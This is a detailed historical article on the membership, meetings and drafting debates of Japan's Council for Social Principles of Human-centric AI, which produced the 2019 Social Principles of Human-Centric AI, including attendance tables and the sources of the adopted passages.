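# The members of Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI

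## How the council was set up and who sat on it

The Japanese government set up the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI in 2018 as an expert body to draft national principles for the use of artificial intelligence. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and its 25 members came mainly from companies, universities and national research institutes. They met eight times between May and December 2018 as a study council (*kentō kaigi* in Japanese). The council proper succeeded it in February 2019 under the same chair, and the government adopted the resulting Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March. These non-binding principles describe what Japan should do to reach Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that joins digital and physical systems to achieve economic growth and solve social problems.

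### The charter

The Cabinet Office and five ministries (communications, education and science, health and labour, economy and industry, and land and transport) issued the charter, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議 運営要綱* (Cabinet Office, 2018), on 25 April 2018. They asked the members for principles that Japan could use in international talks, above all at the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies that was then planning its own recommendation on AI. They also promised a broad inquiry involving industry, academia, the public and government. Meetings were to be open unless the chair decided otherwise. Cabinet Office officials, with help from the five ministries, served as the secretariat and prepared the papers and summaries.

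The Cabinet Office published minutes of all eight meetings, which name each speaker. Their titles differ only in the meeting number. The first, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), covers the meeting of 8 May. At that meeting, an official explained that the phrase "human-centric AI" came from G7 ministers, who had agreed on it as a shared vision in September 2017.

Members had two Japanese texts to build on, and a third was still to be written. In February 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, an academic association, had issued ethical guidelines for researchers. In July the communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, a separate expert body, had published draft guidelines for AI developers, with nine non-binding principles such as transparency, safety and accountability. The third text was to come from Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation and the main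 association of large companies, which had only just started a task force on principles for using AI.

The leaders of all three groups sat on the study council. Sudo chaired the communications ministry's AI conference, Yutaka Matsuo chaired the academic society's ethics committee, and Hiroaki Kitano led the Keidanren task force. Council members had therefore overseen most of the earlier work they were to take into account, and Kitano's group was still writing. The charter also allowed for hearings with foreign companies, and on 31 July staff from Microsoft, IBM and Google presented their companies' principles.

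### The values and principles

The Social Principles contain three values and seven principles. All ten were already in the draft that members discussed on 13 December 2018. The short descriptions here follow the secretariat's summary in the minutes of the eighth meeting (2018).

The values:

- Dignity: people use AI as a tool to extend their abilities, without depending on it or falling under its control.
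- Diversity and inclusion: people with different backgrounds and values can pursue different kinds of happiness.
- Sustainability: AI helps to narrow social gaps and to deal with global problems such as climate change.

The principles:

1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe basic human rights, and people make their own decisions when they use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone, from small children to older people, has the chance to learn about AI.
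3. Privacy: nobody suffers because personal data circulate or serve purposes that the person did not want.
4. Security: society weighs the benefits of automation against the risk of attack and avoids relying on one or a few AI systems.
5. Fair competition: no country or company exploits a dominant hold on AI resources to collect data improperly or compete unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI does not discriminate unjustly, and people can get a suitable explanation of how a system works and uses data.
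7. Innovation: people, research and data move across borders and sectors, and government reforms rules that stand in the way.

### The chair and vice-chair

The study council was under the AI Technology Strategy Council, which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had ordered set up in 2016 to direct AI policy. The Strategy Council's chair, Yuichiro Anzai, a former head of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, chose Sudo to chair the study council, and Sudo chose Kitano as vice-chair.

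Sudo trained as an economist. In 2018 he was a professor in the University of Tokyo's graduate school of information studies and directed a university centre for education research. According to the minutes of the second meeting (2018), he told members on 1 June that his laboratory had long run experiments on nudges and peer pressure, using behavioural economics and psychology. He also said that he, Kitano and the member Hiroshi Nakagawa had visited the headquarters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party two days after the first meeting to talk with its legislators.

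Sudo also held official roles outside the study council. In June 2018 he became chair of a study group on the use of information technology in audits at the Board of Audit, the state auditor, as he reported in the minutes of the third meeting (2018). From that autumn he and another member, Susumu Hirano, also sat on the OECD's expert group on AI. The group's task was to work out the wording of the planned recommendation, as Hirano explained in the minutes of the seventh meeting (2018). Sudo could therefore take the Japanese draft in person to one of the two forums that the charter singled out.

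Kitano was president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, a research company within the Sony group, but the roster lists his Keidanren affiliation first, and he presented Keidanren's work at the first meeting. He also represented Sony in the Partnership on AI, an association founded by Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others. By the autumn, he was one of three experts, including Anzai, who were shaping the government's AI strategy. Hiroto Izumi, a special adviser to the prime minister, explained the choice of these three on 2 October, according to the minutes of the sixth meeting (2018). He said that too many bodies and people had made it hard to settle anything, so the government would try what the three proposed, and they would be to blame if the results were bad.

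### The 25 members

The table gives each member's post in April 2018 and attendance at that year's eight meetings. A proxy is a colleague who attended and spoke in a member's place. The roster lists the names only in Japanese characters. In English, Sudo is also spelled Sudoh.

| Name | Post in April 2018 | Group | In person | By proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osamu Sudo (chair) | Professor, University of Tokyo | University | 8 | 0 |
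| Arisa Ema | Project lecturer, policy research centre, University of Tokyo | University | 4 | 0 |
| Susumu Hirano | Professor of policy studies, Chuo University | University | 6 | 0 |
| Koichi Hori | Professor of engineering, University of Tokyo | University | 7 | 0 |
| Yasuo Kuniyoshi | Professor of information science, University of Tokyo | University | 2 | 0 |
| Takehiro Ohya | Professor of law, Keio University | University | 7 | 0 |
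| Tomoyuki Higuchi | Director-general, Institute of Statistical Mathematics | National institute | 3 | 0 |
| Yutaka Kidawara | Centre head, National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | National institute | 7 | 1 |
| Hiroshi Nakagawa | Group director, RIKEN's AI research centre | National institute | 8 | 0 |
| Satoshi Sekiguchi | Board member, National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology | National institute | 4 | 4 |
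| Hiroaki Kitano (vice-chair) | President, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; head of Keidanren's AI task force | Company | 8 | 0 |
| Kazuto Ataka | Chief strategy officer, Yahoo Japan | Company | 5 | 0 |
| Toshio Iwamoto | President, NTT Data | Company | 3 | 4 |
| Ryota Kanai | Chief executive, Araya | Company | 5 | 0 |
| Hiroshi Maruyama | Fellow, Preferred Networks | Company | 6 | 2 |
| Miho Naganuma | Specialist in regulation, NEC | Company | 4 | 2 |
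| Hinae Niori | President, manma | Company | 6 | 0 |
| Isamu Takahara | Office head, Toyota; professor, University of Tsukuba | Company | 5 | 0 |
| Haruo Takeda | Chief engineer for research and development, Hitachi | Company | 5 | 0 |
| Shinichi Urakawa | Director, Sompo Japan Nipponkoa Insurance | Company | 6 | 2 |
| Hiroshi Yamakawa | Director, Dwango AI Laboratory; head, Whole Brain Architecture Initiative | Company | 4 | 0 |
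| Yutaka Hatori | Executive board member, Japan Medical Association | Professional association | 8 | 0 |
| Yutaka Matsuo | President, Japan Deep Learning Association; ethics chair, Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | Professional association | 3 | 3 |
| Shinnosuke Fukuoka | Lawyer, Nishimura & Asahi | Law firm | 7 | 1 |
| Noriko Kondo | Secretary-general, Rotech Kenkyukai, a group on technology for older people | Civil society | 5 | 0 |

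On this count, companies have eleven seats, universities six, national institutes four and professional associations two, with one each for law firms and civil society. Several members fit more than one category. Takahara held posts at both Toyota and the University of Tsukuba. Matsuo ran a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, but he told the first meeting that he was taking part for the deep-learning association, and the attendance lists from July show only that post. Niori's manma was a company in 2018, but later rosters list it as a non-profit. If Takahara and Matsuo count as academics and Niori as civil society, companies still have nine seats to the universities' eight. Companies fall behind only if both Kitano and Yamakawa are also reclassified, Kitano under associations for his Keidanren affiliation and Yamakawa under civil society for his research initiative. Neither change would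 make industry's share of the membership much smaller, since Keidanren is itself a business body.

The University of Tokyo supplied four of the six university members, or five people counting Matsuo. Only five of the 25 members came from law and the social sciences (Sudo, Ohya, Hirano, Fukuoka and Ema). Ema, who does fieldwork on technology and society, introduced herself in the minutes of the fourth meeting (2018) as probably one of the few members on the social-science side.

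Four members were women: Ema, Kondo, Naganuma and Niori. They never all attended the same meeting in 2018, and Kondo was the only one at the first. On 2 October, after a UNESCO panel in Paris where about half the speakers and half the audience were women, Hori told his colleagues that the study council had too many men by world standards.

No trade union had a seat, nor did any organisation for consumers, human rights or people with disabilities. Only Kondo's group and, on a generous reading, Niori's firm represented "the public" that the charter promised to include. Hatori often brought up patients, but he represented the doctors' association. Members heard about labour questions from an official of the health and labour ministry, who summarised a report from the Labour Policy Council, a government advisory body that includes both unions and employers. Kondo was the only member who asked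 the official a question. Staff of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, observed every meeting, but the Consumer Affairs Agency appears in none of the eight attendance lists.

### Who came

The council had 25 members and met eight times, so full attendance would have been 200. Members attended in person 136 times and sent proxies 19 times, leaving 45 absences. Sudo, Kitano, Nakagawa and Hatori attended every meeting. Ohya and Hori each missed one, and Kidawara and Fukuoka each attended seven and sent a proxy to the other.

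Proxies came mostly from companies and national institutes, and no university member sent one. The larger organisations were therefore represented more often than their members attended in person. The clearest case is NTT Data, which was represented at seven meetings, although Iwamoto attended three. Proxies were not always familiar with the discussion. NTT Data sent two, and the second apologised in September that, as a newcomer, he might miss the point, according to the minutes of the fifth meeting (2018).

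Kuniyoshi attended two of the eight meetings, the fewest of any member. At the second one he attended, he blamed his schedule for his absences and called himself a "dropout" (translated) who might be raising points that the others had already settled. Higuchi attended three meetings. Ema and Yamakawa each missed four, and Ema's first was the fourth meeting, at the end of July, after the secretariat had circulated an outline of the text. Matsuo missed the last two meetings, at which members went through the draft.

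Eight members neither attended the last meeting of 2018, on 13 December, nor sent anyone, more than at any other meeting. But attendance is a poor measure of who shaped the text, because much of the writing happened between meetings. Kuniyoshi helped draft the innovation principle. Hirano, absent on 13 December, had written a passage with Nakagawa, and Nakagawa and Hori passed on points that Ema had made to them. Attendance is a better guide to who could answer an objection on the spot, an advantage held by the chair, the vice-chair and a handful of regulars.

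### The change of February 2019

While the members were drafting, the government reorganized the structure above them. Its AI action plan of August 2018 had been criticized as merely a compilation of what each ministry was already doing. In September a group of ministers took up a new strategy from Anzai, Kitano and their colleague. Officials planned to present the finished strategy to the world together with the Social Principles in the spring.

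A decision of 15 February 2019 then replaced the study council with the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI. The word *kentō* ("study") was dropped from the Japanese name, and Sudo remained chair. The council met on 28 February, a month before the government adopted the text. It inherited a draft that already contained the three values and seven principles, which the study council had put in place by December.

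## What the members argued for in the first four meetings

At the first meeting, on 8 May 2018, Sudo asked every member present what the principles should achieve. Three members gave presentations on 1 June and three more on 5 July. On 31 July the foreign companies gave the presentations, and four members submitted papers instead. Members had no text to discuss until July, when the secretariat brought a rough outline, so most of the early disputes were about the principles' purpose.

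### Competition or common good

Kitano began by saying that Japan must not lose the competition in AI. Speaking for Keidanren, he said that ethical guidelines were useless if Japanese firms ended up on American or Chinese platforms, because they would have to accept the platform owners' practices. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, he compared Japan's position to being about 5–0 down in football after the away leg. Matsuo had concluded from his work on the academic society's ethical guidelines that Japan, too, could not put principles into practice without success in industry. Chinese start-ups often visited his laboratory for advice, and he found their technology far ahead.

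Hori, who had spent his career in AI research, disagreed. The principles were meant for international use, so he saw little need to discuss whether Japan won or lost, and preferred to ask what would be good for humanity. He also thought members should consider several visions of a desirable society, which might even reveal ways to succeed that differed from Google's or Amazon's.

Ohya accepted that the government needed results for industry, but argued on tactical grounds that other countries would ignore a proposal that Japan justified by the benefit to its own companies. Japan had to present its interests in attractive general language, he said, particularly because the European Union had so many votes in international talks. This approach combined the general wording Hori wanted with Kitano's aim of serving Japan's interests. Takeda, Hitachi's chief engineer for research, made a similar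 case. He said that a text the United States and China rejected would be a Japanese strategy and not a principle, but that the council's text should also leave Japan better off than having no text, even if nobody could say so openly.

One of Ataka's proposals combined the two aims. He wanted the benefits of AI to spread around the world, and because some of the latest results were available only in Chinese, he suggested a ban on sharing advanced technical material in any language but English. Matsuo, who described Japan as a small country caught between two giants, thought the ban would be an effective strategy.

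Maruyama, who also came from industry, was less pessimistic. In June, he asked the government to stop suggesting that Japan had already lost. He said this discouraged researchers who were competing with the best in the world. Kitano doubted that an agreement between governments could do much. He said Google and Amazon never mentioned the OECD in their discussions with him and made their own rules. He still wanted governments to have a role, and pointed to the UN's climate bodies as a possible model.

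The members returned to the argument on 5 July, when Kitano said that the reason to settle ethics and privacy was to let Japan then run at full speed. Ataka wanted funded targets with dates, like China's for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Yamakawa, who ran an AI laboratory, expected development to accelerate whatever the council did. According to the minutes of the third meeting, he suggested that the council concentrate on preparing society to cope. On 31 July, Hori objected to a line in the secretariat's paper about Japan becoming a model country that attracts talent and funds. He could accept it as an internal aim, but thought it undignified to mention funds in a message to the world.

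### Law before or after the accident

Ohya, a legal philosopher, warned his colleagues against being too wary of law, because the public in a democracy may demand harsh rules when an unexpected danger appears. He said Japan had left drones unregulated and, after problems arose, imposed strict aviation rules that took great effort to loosen. He therefore wanted some law in place beforehand, light enough not to deter developers. He used "regulation" to mean everything from binding law to voluntary codes.

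He explained this in his presentation at the second meeting on 1 June, according to the minutes. He argued that accidents involving AI are certain to happen, although nobody knows what form they will take. If the law does not assign the loss to anyone, the victim bears it, and the public tends to side with victims. For example, most people supported heavier penalties for negligent driving, even though a driver is about as likely to cause such an accident as to suffer one.

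The traditional answer is liability for fault, under which people pay for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Ohya thought AI weakened both conditions. Developers and users may be unable to predict what a machine-learning system will do, and when many fast systems interact, people may foresee harm but be too slow to stop it. He listed several replacements, including compulsory insurance, as with cars, and liability without fault, as with nuclear accidents. He said the choice should depend on what is at stake, with more protection for life than for property and more freedom inside a laboratory than outside it.

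Hirano also argued for prevention, but was less keen on formal rules. He specialised in product liability and internet law, and had led an insurance committee for a robot industry association. A leading company told him at the time that it could soon sell robots for the home but was afraid to, because a single accident would damage its reputation. It envied carmakers, whose products were already on the market. Hirano wanted loose measures, which he compared to preventive medicine, to head off problems and make the public more willing to accept AI.

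Yusuke Suzuki, who stood in for Fukuoka at the first meeting, worked on corporate scandals at the same law firm. Suzuki said that companies increasingly faced public anger for breaches of ethics as well as of law, and that people disagree about what is ethical. Lawyers therefore look for procedures that make a decision defensible, even if nobody can prove it right. Suzuki agreed with Ohya that preventive measures could encourage firms to use AI, but did not say whether they should be law. The three lawyers differed mainly over what form the measures should take. All of them presented prevention as helpful to business, which made it easier for the company members to accept.

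Fukuoka himself attended in June and said that clients sometimes asked for performance guarantees that no statistical system can meet. He assumed that ordinary consumers understood the limits of such systems even less. He suggested educating consumers, much as people are taught not to run with a kitchen knife.

Urakawa, an insurance executive, saw existing law as the problem. In his July presentation, he said his company could use AI to estimate the money it must set aside for claims with roughly 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, but the tax authorities required a calculation for each case. Naganuma, NEC's specialist in regulation, presented technical standards as another route. International bodies had only begun to write them for AI, so Japan could still shape them. She advised moving quickly where risks were low and treating separately the harder cases in which AI guides human judgement.

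### What "AI" means

Maruyama missed the first meeting but sent an opinion paper from Preferred Networks, a deep-learning company, which a colleague presented. It distinguished three senses of "AI":

- A: general AI, the humanlike kind found in cartoons and films.
- B: complex digital systems, often linked to one another, whether or not they learn.
- C: statistical machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from example data.

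According to the paper, members could not discuss dangers precisely until they knew which sense of "AI" they meant. For instance, Facebook's possible influence on the American presidential election was a different problem from AI in the narrow sense.

In June, Maruyama ranked the three senses and said he wanted the council to spend its time on sense B. He thought general AI could wait. He considered machine learning very important for industry and predicted that within two years more than half of new software would contain it, but Japan had already started work on contract guidelines and on engineering methods for building such systems reliably.

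Maruyama worried that whoever controls the flow of data can steer people's choices, which democracy and capitalism assume are free. He mentioned China's use of personal credit ratings and shared the fear that digital control could become a rival to liberal democracy. He argued that society needed safeguards to stop any company or government from exploiting human weaknesses in this way. In a second opinion paper, for the July meeting, he gave an example modelled on cigarette warnings, in which a web page designed to influence visitors in ways they would hardly notice would have to tell them so. He doubted that this was feasible and offered it to start a discussion.

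Kanai, a former brain researcher who had founded an AI company, shared the concern but was unsure of the answer. He said some people might be happier if a system guided them well, and a society that accepted this might even become stronger. Hori supported sense B because he expected new kinds of AI that were not machine learning. Ohya agreed that general AI was a low priority but warned against exempting it, because companies would then call their products general AI and regulators would have to prove them wrong.

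The members also discussed what the council's highest value should be. Kitano reported that Keidanren was building its plans around happiness, and on 31 July Ataka proposed "AI-Ready for Happiness" as the overall message. Maruyama asked whether happiness should really rank highest. According to the minutes of the fourth meeting, Ohya replied that happiness was essential, but that people had to be able to pursue it together with freedom and self-determination.

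### The dispute over the name

Towards the end of the first meeting, Hori said that "AI society" in the title was misleading, because it would normally mean a society made up of AIs. He suggested "AI-using" or "AI-embedded" society. Ataka then argued that the title should drop "human-centric". He said that "artificial" already means made by humans, so AI is human-centred by nature. He called the phrase a "self-contradiction" (translated), though his argument was that it was redundant.

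Sudo defended "human-centric" as a common expression in Europe and the United States that sounded odd only in Japanese. Nakagawa added that people there would understand the term because they think of AI as a tool. On Hori's point, Sudo said a subtitle might have to do, since the ministries had already set up the body under its official name.

Nakagawa's defence depended on AI being a tool, and members soon questioned whether it was one. The secretariat's July outline described AI as a friendly tool for people, and Hori welcomed this description. Fukuoka asked whether it deliberately left out stronger forms of AI, and whether something people cannot control is still a tool. Yamakawa argued that even if each system was a tool, a network of them might fail too fast for people to repair, and would then need to act on its own judgement. By the end of July, Nakagawa and Iwamoto preferred to speak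 of people and AI as parts of one ecosystem.

### Who must explain, and to whom

Hirano noticed that the July outline omitted accountability, and also controllability, which the communications ministry's AI conference had included in its draft guidelines. Nakagawa thought that the usual Japanese translation of accountability, "responsibility to explain", stopped people from thinking further. A company might explain a decision correctly and still leave the person affected unable to understand or accept it.

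Sudo wondered whether that standard was realistic, since he had hardly ever seen a whole faculty agree on anything. Hirano replied that product liability law does not generally require users to be fully convinced. The test is whether the maker gave adequate instructions and warnings, and too many warnings can make people ignore the important ones. Nakagawa said that he did not expect perfection either, but wanted the council to consider how to divide responsibility in a way people would accept.

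Maruyama challenged the idea that deep learning cannot be explained. With the same data, settings and input, a deep learning program always produces the same output, so an engineer can account for it bit by bit, though a person may not be able to understand that account. He saw a similar limit on control, because software that controls a complex system must itself be complex. He concluded that society had to be prepared to use systems that people could neither understand nor control.

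Ohya clarified part of this on 31 July. He said that "he raised his hand towards an approaching car" describes a physical event, while "he hailed a taxi" gives its meaning. Accountability requires the second kind of description and a legitimate reason. A judge, for example, cannot justify a ruling by saying he was in a bad mood. Anyone who cannot give a legitimate reason must make amends, for instance by paying compensation. Maruyama welcomed the distinction. On this view, developers could explain a deep-learning system by saying what they wanted it for and why they chose its training data. Nakagawa still insisted that the listener must be able to understand the explanation.

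### An AI-Ready society and who gains from it

The idea of an AI-Ready society came from Keidanren's task force. Kitano introduced it at the first meeting, saying that new technology achieves little unless organisations and society change too. Ataka, who worked on the same task force, proposed an "AI-Ready planet". Less than a month after the first meeting, the secretariat made AI-Ready the theme of the June meeting and presented it as a stage on the way to Society 5.0. Fukuoka said he had never heard the term but liked it.

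In his June presentation, Ataka contrasted Japan as it was with an AI-Ready Japan, where everyone would learn mathematics and data skills, whatever their main subject, and teenagers would be able to make small adjustments to AI systems. He suggested having pupils build AI on cheap computers in compulsory technology classes. In his AI-Ready Japan, every industry would benefit and most data would be ready to use almost immediately. At the time, he said, a Japanese company could need a month just to extract its own data. By the end of July he was arguing that access to the benefits of data and AI would become a basic human right. NTT Data's proxy admitted that most of the problems Ataka described applied to the company, and asked how to become AI-Ready. Kitano doubted that gradual steps would be fast enough. Ema pointed out that despite all the talk of speed, the secretariat's paper included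 very little about when the AI-Ready society should arrive.

Other members cared more about who would hold the data. Kanai had left academia partly because young researchers could not get enough data. He thought the public's real fear about AI was a winner-takes-all outcome, in which already powerful organisations, such as Google or the Chinese government, gained even more power. He wanted rules to prevent that.

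Nakagawa proposed giving each person an AI agent that would hold their data from birth to death and deal with the outside world through contracts. Kuniyoshi, a robotics researcher, said the essential point was individual control. He argued that people should decide who receives their data and share in the gains, with AI helping those who lack the knowledge to judge for themselves. He saw this as the exact opposite of a few large companies taking everything. Nakagawa's institute was already preparing to test personal control of medical data with several hospitals.

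Kondo drew on her group's 30 years of volunteer work on dementia care. Smart speakers and small robots were very popular among the older computer users she knew, and she hoped AI might help prevent or relieve dementia. She had seen no published surveys of how people used the devices. In July she told the experts that talking only to one another was no good, and asked companies and officials to explain their plans in plainer language. Niori, who worked with young families, had met schoolchildren who expected AI to take their jobs. Sudo replied that many existing jobs would disappear and that people would need new skills. Niori said she meant that people clung to today's jobs because they could not picture the new ones.

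From the start, Hatori asked for care with the data of people who have rare, genetic or hard-to-treat diseases, because a mistake could do irreparable harm, but he did not want to slow AI down. In his July presentation, he described how a person's health records are scattered among schools, employers and care services. He also described how the Japan Medical Association had gathered about seven million check-up records in a standard format. He complained that one city's privacy rules had kept patients at its hospitals out of cancer statistics.

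The wishes for more data and for better protection both came up on 31 July, when Kitano, who also chaired a health ministry group, proposed a fast track for AI that reads medical images. One obstacle was that patients usually consented to research but not to commercial use. Hatori supported the plan but repeated his warning about rare diseases, and asked the data protection regulator's official what was preventing the plan. The official did not know the details of the ministry's project and could not answer. Nakagawa said the underlying difficulty was that researchers need to link an image, which rarely identifies anyone by itself, to the patient's case history.

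## How the text was drafted and where members' arguments appear in it

The secretariat wrote every version of the text until November 2018, and in the early autumn members could only ask for changes. Some members then wrote their own draft in about five weeks, and Sudo, Kitano and the secretariat edited it for publication.

### The secretariat's outlines

At the fifth meeting, on 5 September, the secretariat presented members' written comments on the July outline and a plan for the whole document, with happiness at the top, the AI-Ready society below it and six groups of principles at the bottom. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, one unnamed member opposed adopting Keidanren's framework unchanged because it left out accountability. Ema wanted the plan to begin with the purpose of AI, and asked, "AI-Ready for what?" She also disliked a line about making the public receptive to AI,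 because it implied that anyone who understood AI would accept it. She wanted room for discussion, and for people and companies that chose not to use AI.

Kitano said at that meeting that most existing AI principles, including much of the secretariat's list, were rules for developers. He suggested adding principles for society, such as ones on education and changing jobs. Maruyama asked whether that had not been the council's task all along. On 2 October, Kitano presented a chart that separated social principles, mainly for governments, from development principles. Nobody objected, and the final document focuses on the social principles.

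The secretariat's outline of 2 October had seven principles, but they were not the final seven. One was that public authorities should not interfere too much. The minutes of the sixth meeting show that this was probably a misunderstanding. Maruyama's proxy thought the secretariat had taken it from Maruyama's remarks about states competing for control of the digital world, which was a different point. The principle was no longer in the text by November.

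The same meeting shaped the three values. The outline listed five elements of a good society, which Kitano said came from an interim report by Keidanren, the business federation. He said Keidanren had since concluded that two of them, diversity and sustainability, mattered most. Fukuoka, a commercial lawyer, asked the secretariat to consider human dignity as well, citing the UN Charter and people's fear of what AI would mean for them as human beings. The next draft listed dignity, diversity and sustainability as its three values, and an official explained that dignity had come from the discussion.

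Members had expected a small team to start writing after the October meeting. Instead, the secretariat rebuilt the text itself and brought it to the seventh meeting, on 6 November. According to the minutes, the draft already had the three values, the five parts of an AI-Ready society (people, social systems, industry, innovation and governance) and the final seven principles, so the main headings were in place before any member began writing.

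### The members' draft

Sudo, Kitano and the secretariat chose the writers. The minutes of the eighth meeting, on 13 December, identify eight of them:

- People: Nakagawa and Hirano
- Social systems: Ohya, who also shared responsibility for the privacy principle
- Governance: Hori and Ema
- Fair competition: Fukuoka
- Innovation: Kuniyoshi and Sekiguchi

Seven of the eight named writers worked at universities or national institutes, and the other, Fukuoka, was at a law firm. Companies had the most seats on the council, but none of their members was a named writer. The company members mostly influenced this draft by criticising it, though Kitano was also one of its final editors.

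The members had reason to read the draft closely, because the *Nikkei* business newspaper had reported on its front page on 27 November that the principles would centre on making companies accountable. The article had also mentioned legislation. Sudo opened the December meeting by denying any such plan. He preferred the *Mainichi* newspaper's headline, which was about using AI rather than regulating it. Fukuoka had learned from the *Nikkei* article that readers would take a statement of ideals as a list of duties. Kitano warned that people would not read the footnotes, so the main text had to be safe on its own.

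Fukuoka's main worry was a clause that required AI systems using personal data to ensure that the data were accurate and to give the person concerned a real say. He thought the clause went further than European law and could make targeted advertising very difficult. Ohya replied that the writers had meant something much weaker than the European rules. Urakawa said his insurance company was moving close to the European standard. Nakagawa suggested limiting the clause to data that affect privacy, and the adopted text has this limit.

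The members also disagreed about how to word the protection of human rights. The secretariat had listed values such as freedom and equality, but Hori feared that readers would think AI could infringe anything not on the list. He wrote instead that AI must not infringe the rights guaranteed by "the constitution". Sudo added "of Japan" to specify which one, but Kitano found that too narrow. Ohya offered a choice between "the constitution and international norms" (translated) and "basic human rights". Fukuoka wanted the shorter version, because a totalitarian constitution might not protect freedom of religion. Hori preferred the longer one, and it is in the adopted text.

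### The public consultation and adoption

The public consultation ran from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and produced 115 comments. According to the minutes of the council's 28 February meeting, eight individuals sent 23 of them and ten organisations sent 92. The organisations that the secretariat named at the meeting were all technology companies or their associations: Intel, IBM Japan, Fujitsu, Salesforce, the software industry group BSA, and JEITA, which represents Japan's electronics industry. As far as these names show, the consultation mostly gave another chance to comment to an industry that already had many seats on the council.

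Most of the changes the secretariat proposed in response were a few words long. It added the limits of AI technology to the education principle, and added ethics and economics to the fields of research Japan should develop. It also strengthened the passages on international cooperation and on opening up government data. It left other ideas for later, such as a suggestion from Salesforce and BSA that governments consider appointing officials responsible for ethics.

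Kitano chaired the February meeting because Sudo was away. Ohya, Maruyama, Fukuoka and Ema were also absent, although several comments concerned passages they had written or shaped. Many commenters found the definition of AI too broad. The definition followed Maruyama's view that the principles should cover complex information systems in general. Urakawa suggested borrowing from the EU's expert group, which defined AI by its intelligent behaviour. Kitano said the council must either explain its definition better or move closer to the EU's. The adopted text keeps the broad definition, with a long footnote that quotes the EU group and explains why a strict definition would be inappropriate.

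Higuchi also defended a statement that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. The secretariat wanted to soften it because a commenter had advised against absolute claims. Higuchi said that this weakened an important warning against trusting AI beyond its abilities. Kitano agreed, and the adopted text still describes always responding properly as "impossible" (translated), at least with the technology now foreseeable.

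In February 2019, the secretariat moved the expert council under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, so that the Social Principles would become the position of the whole government. The ministers' body adopted them on 29 March.

### One sentence from July to March

The sentence on what people should be able to learn about an AI system changed more than most. It began with Ohya's argument on 31 July that accountability requires a legitimate reason for a decision rather than a description of how the system works.

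In September, the secretariat placed accountability, fairness and transparency under the heading of safe use. They had no place in the October outline, and the secretariat asked members how to handle them because there had been little discussion. Kitano's chart put them among the rules for developers. In November they became a principle for society, under which people should receive, as far as possible, an explanation of how an AI system works, including how it obtains and uses data.

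Ohya then said that a company can be accountable in two ways. It can show people how a system works and let them decide whether to use it, or it can keep the details to itself and answer for the results. He suggested that companies keep enough material to explain a system's behaviour, even if trade secrets meant that only investigators could see it. NEC's proxy added that standards bodies were starting to use "explainability" for what ordinary people can understand and "transparency" for what experts can learn from records such as logs.

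The December draft still called for an explanation of how the system works. Maruyama objected that this was too detailed and invited the misunderstanding Ohya had warned about, and he asked for Ohya's help. Ohya proposed that people be told that AI is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what ensures that its results are appropriate. Nakagawa agreed, because he doubted that anyone could explain the inner workings in a way people would understand and feared that the demand would hold back development. Kitano compared AI to smartphones, which nearly everyone uses and almost nobody would understand even after an explanation.

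In the consultation, Fujitsu and BSA still found the demand for explanations suited to the situation too prescriptive. The secretariat proposed adding wording about ensuring appropriate and reliable results for each use. The adopted sentence requires that people receive a suitable explanation, depending on the use and situation, of matters such as the three Ohya had listed. Companies therefore still have to give explanations, but they have no general duty to explain the inner workings of their systems. This closely follows Ohya's argument from July, although it was added to the text only because Maruyama objected.

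### Other passages and their sources

The table compares other parts of the adopted text with what members had said. "Recorded request" means the minutes show a named member asking for the change before it appeared. "Match only" means a member or group had made a similar argument, but the minutes record no request for the passage. "Earlier text" means the point was already in one of the documents the council had to take into account.

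| Adopted text | Possible source | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Data should be available in a "fresh" (translated) and safe form | Ataka asked for the word on 6 November | Recorded request |
| When using AI, people decide for themselves how to use it | Maruyama proposed "when using AI" on 6 November, in place of a reference to AI's suggestions | Recorded request |
| Policymakers and managers must understand AI accurately | Maruyama asked on 13 December for higher standards for policymakers | Recorded request |
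| Education covers bias in data and bias caused by how people use them | Higuchi asked for both on 6 November | Recorded request |
| Separate clauses cover dominant countries and dominant companies | Fukuoka said on 6 November that the draft mixed them up | Recorded request |
| AI treats people fairly "under its design concept" (translated) | Kidawara proposed the phrase on 13 December | Recorded request |
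| Everyone can learn about AI, mathematics and data science | Ataka's presentation in June | Match only |
| Wealth and influence must not become too concentrated | Kanai's warning in May about a winner-takes-all outcome | Match only |
| Society must become AI-Ready | Keidanren's task force | Match only |
| Privacy, security, transparency and accountability are principles | The communications ministry's draft guidelines of 2017 | Earlier text |

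Sudo, Kitano and the secretariat did much of the editing by email, so it doesn't appear in the minutes. The absence of a member's request from the minutes is therefore weak evidence that the member had no influence, especially in Kitano's case.

Some of the recorded requests clearly drew on members' work. Higuchi, who ran a statistics institute, insisted that data always contain some bias. Kidawara's institute developed speech recognition, and he worried that a demand for completely fair data would require it to handle every dialect. Urakawa had already objected that ordinary companies could hardly build AI under such a rule. But a member's employer or profession does not explain every request. Hori, an engineer, brought up the constitution, which would have been hard to predict.

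The AI-Ready section shows Keidanren's influence most clearly, although nobody needed to ask for it. In December, Sudo said the secretariat had set the term as a theme. At that meeting, Kondo still found it hard to understand. An official admitted not knowing whether people abroad would recognise the term, but wanted Japan to promote it. On 19 February 2019, Keidanren published its own AI strategy under the same slogan. Kitano had led that work too, and told the council that many people belonged to both groups.

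The education principle has more than one likely source. Ataka had called for everyone to learn mathematics and data skills, but the government's AI strategy, which Kitano helped to write, had too. The strategy included compulsory courses in AI, mathematics and data science for all university students within three years. Maruyama's and Higuchi's additions are easier to trace because they changed particular sentences.

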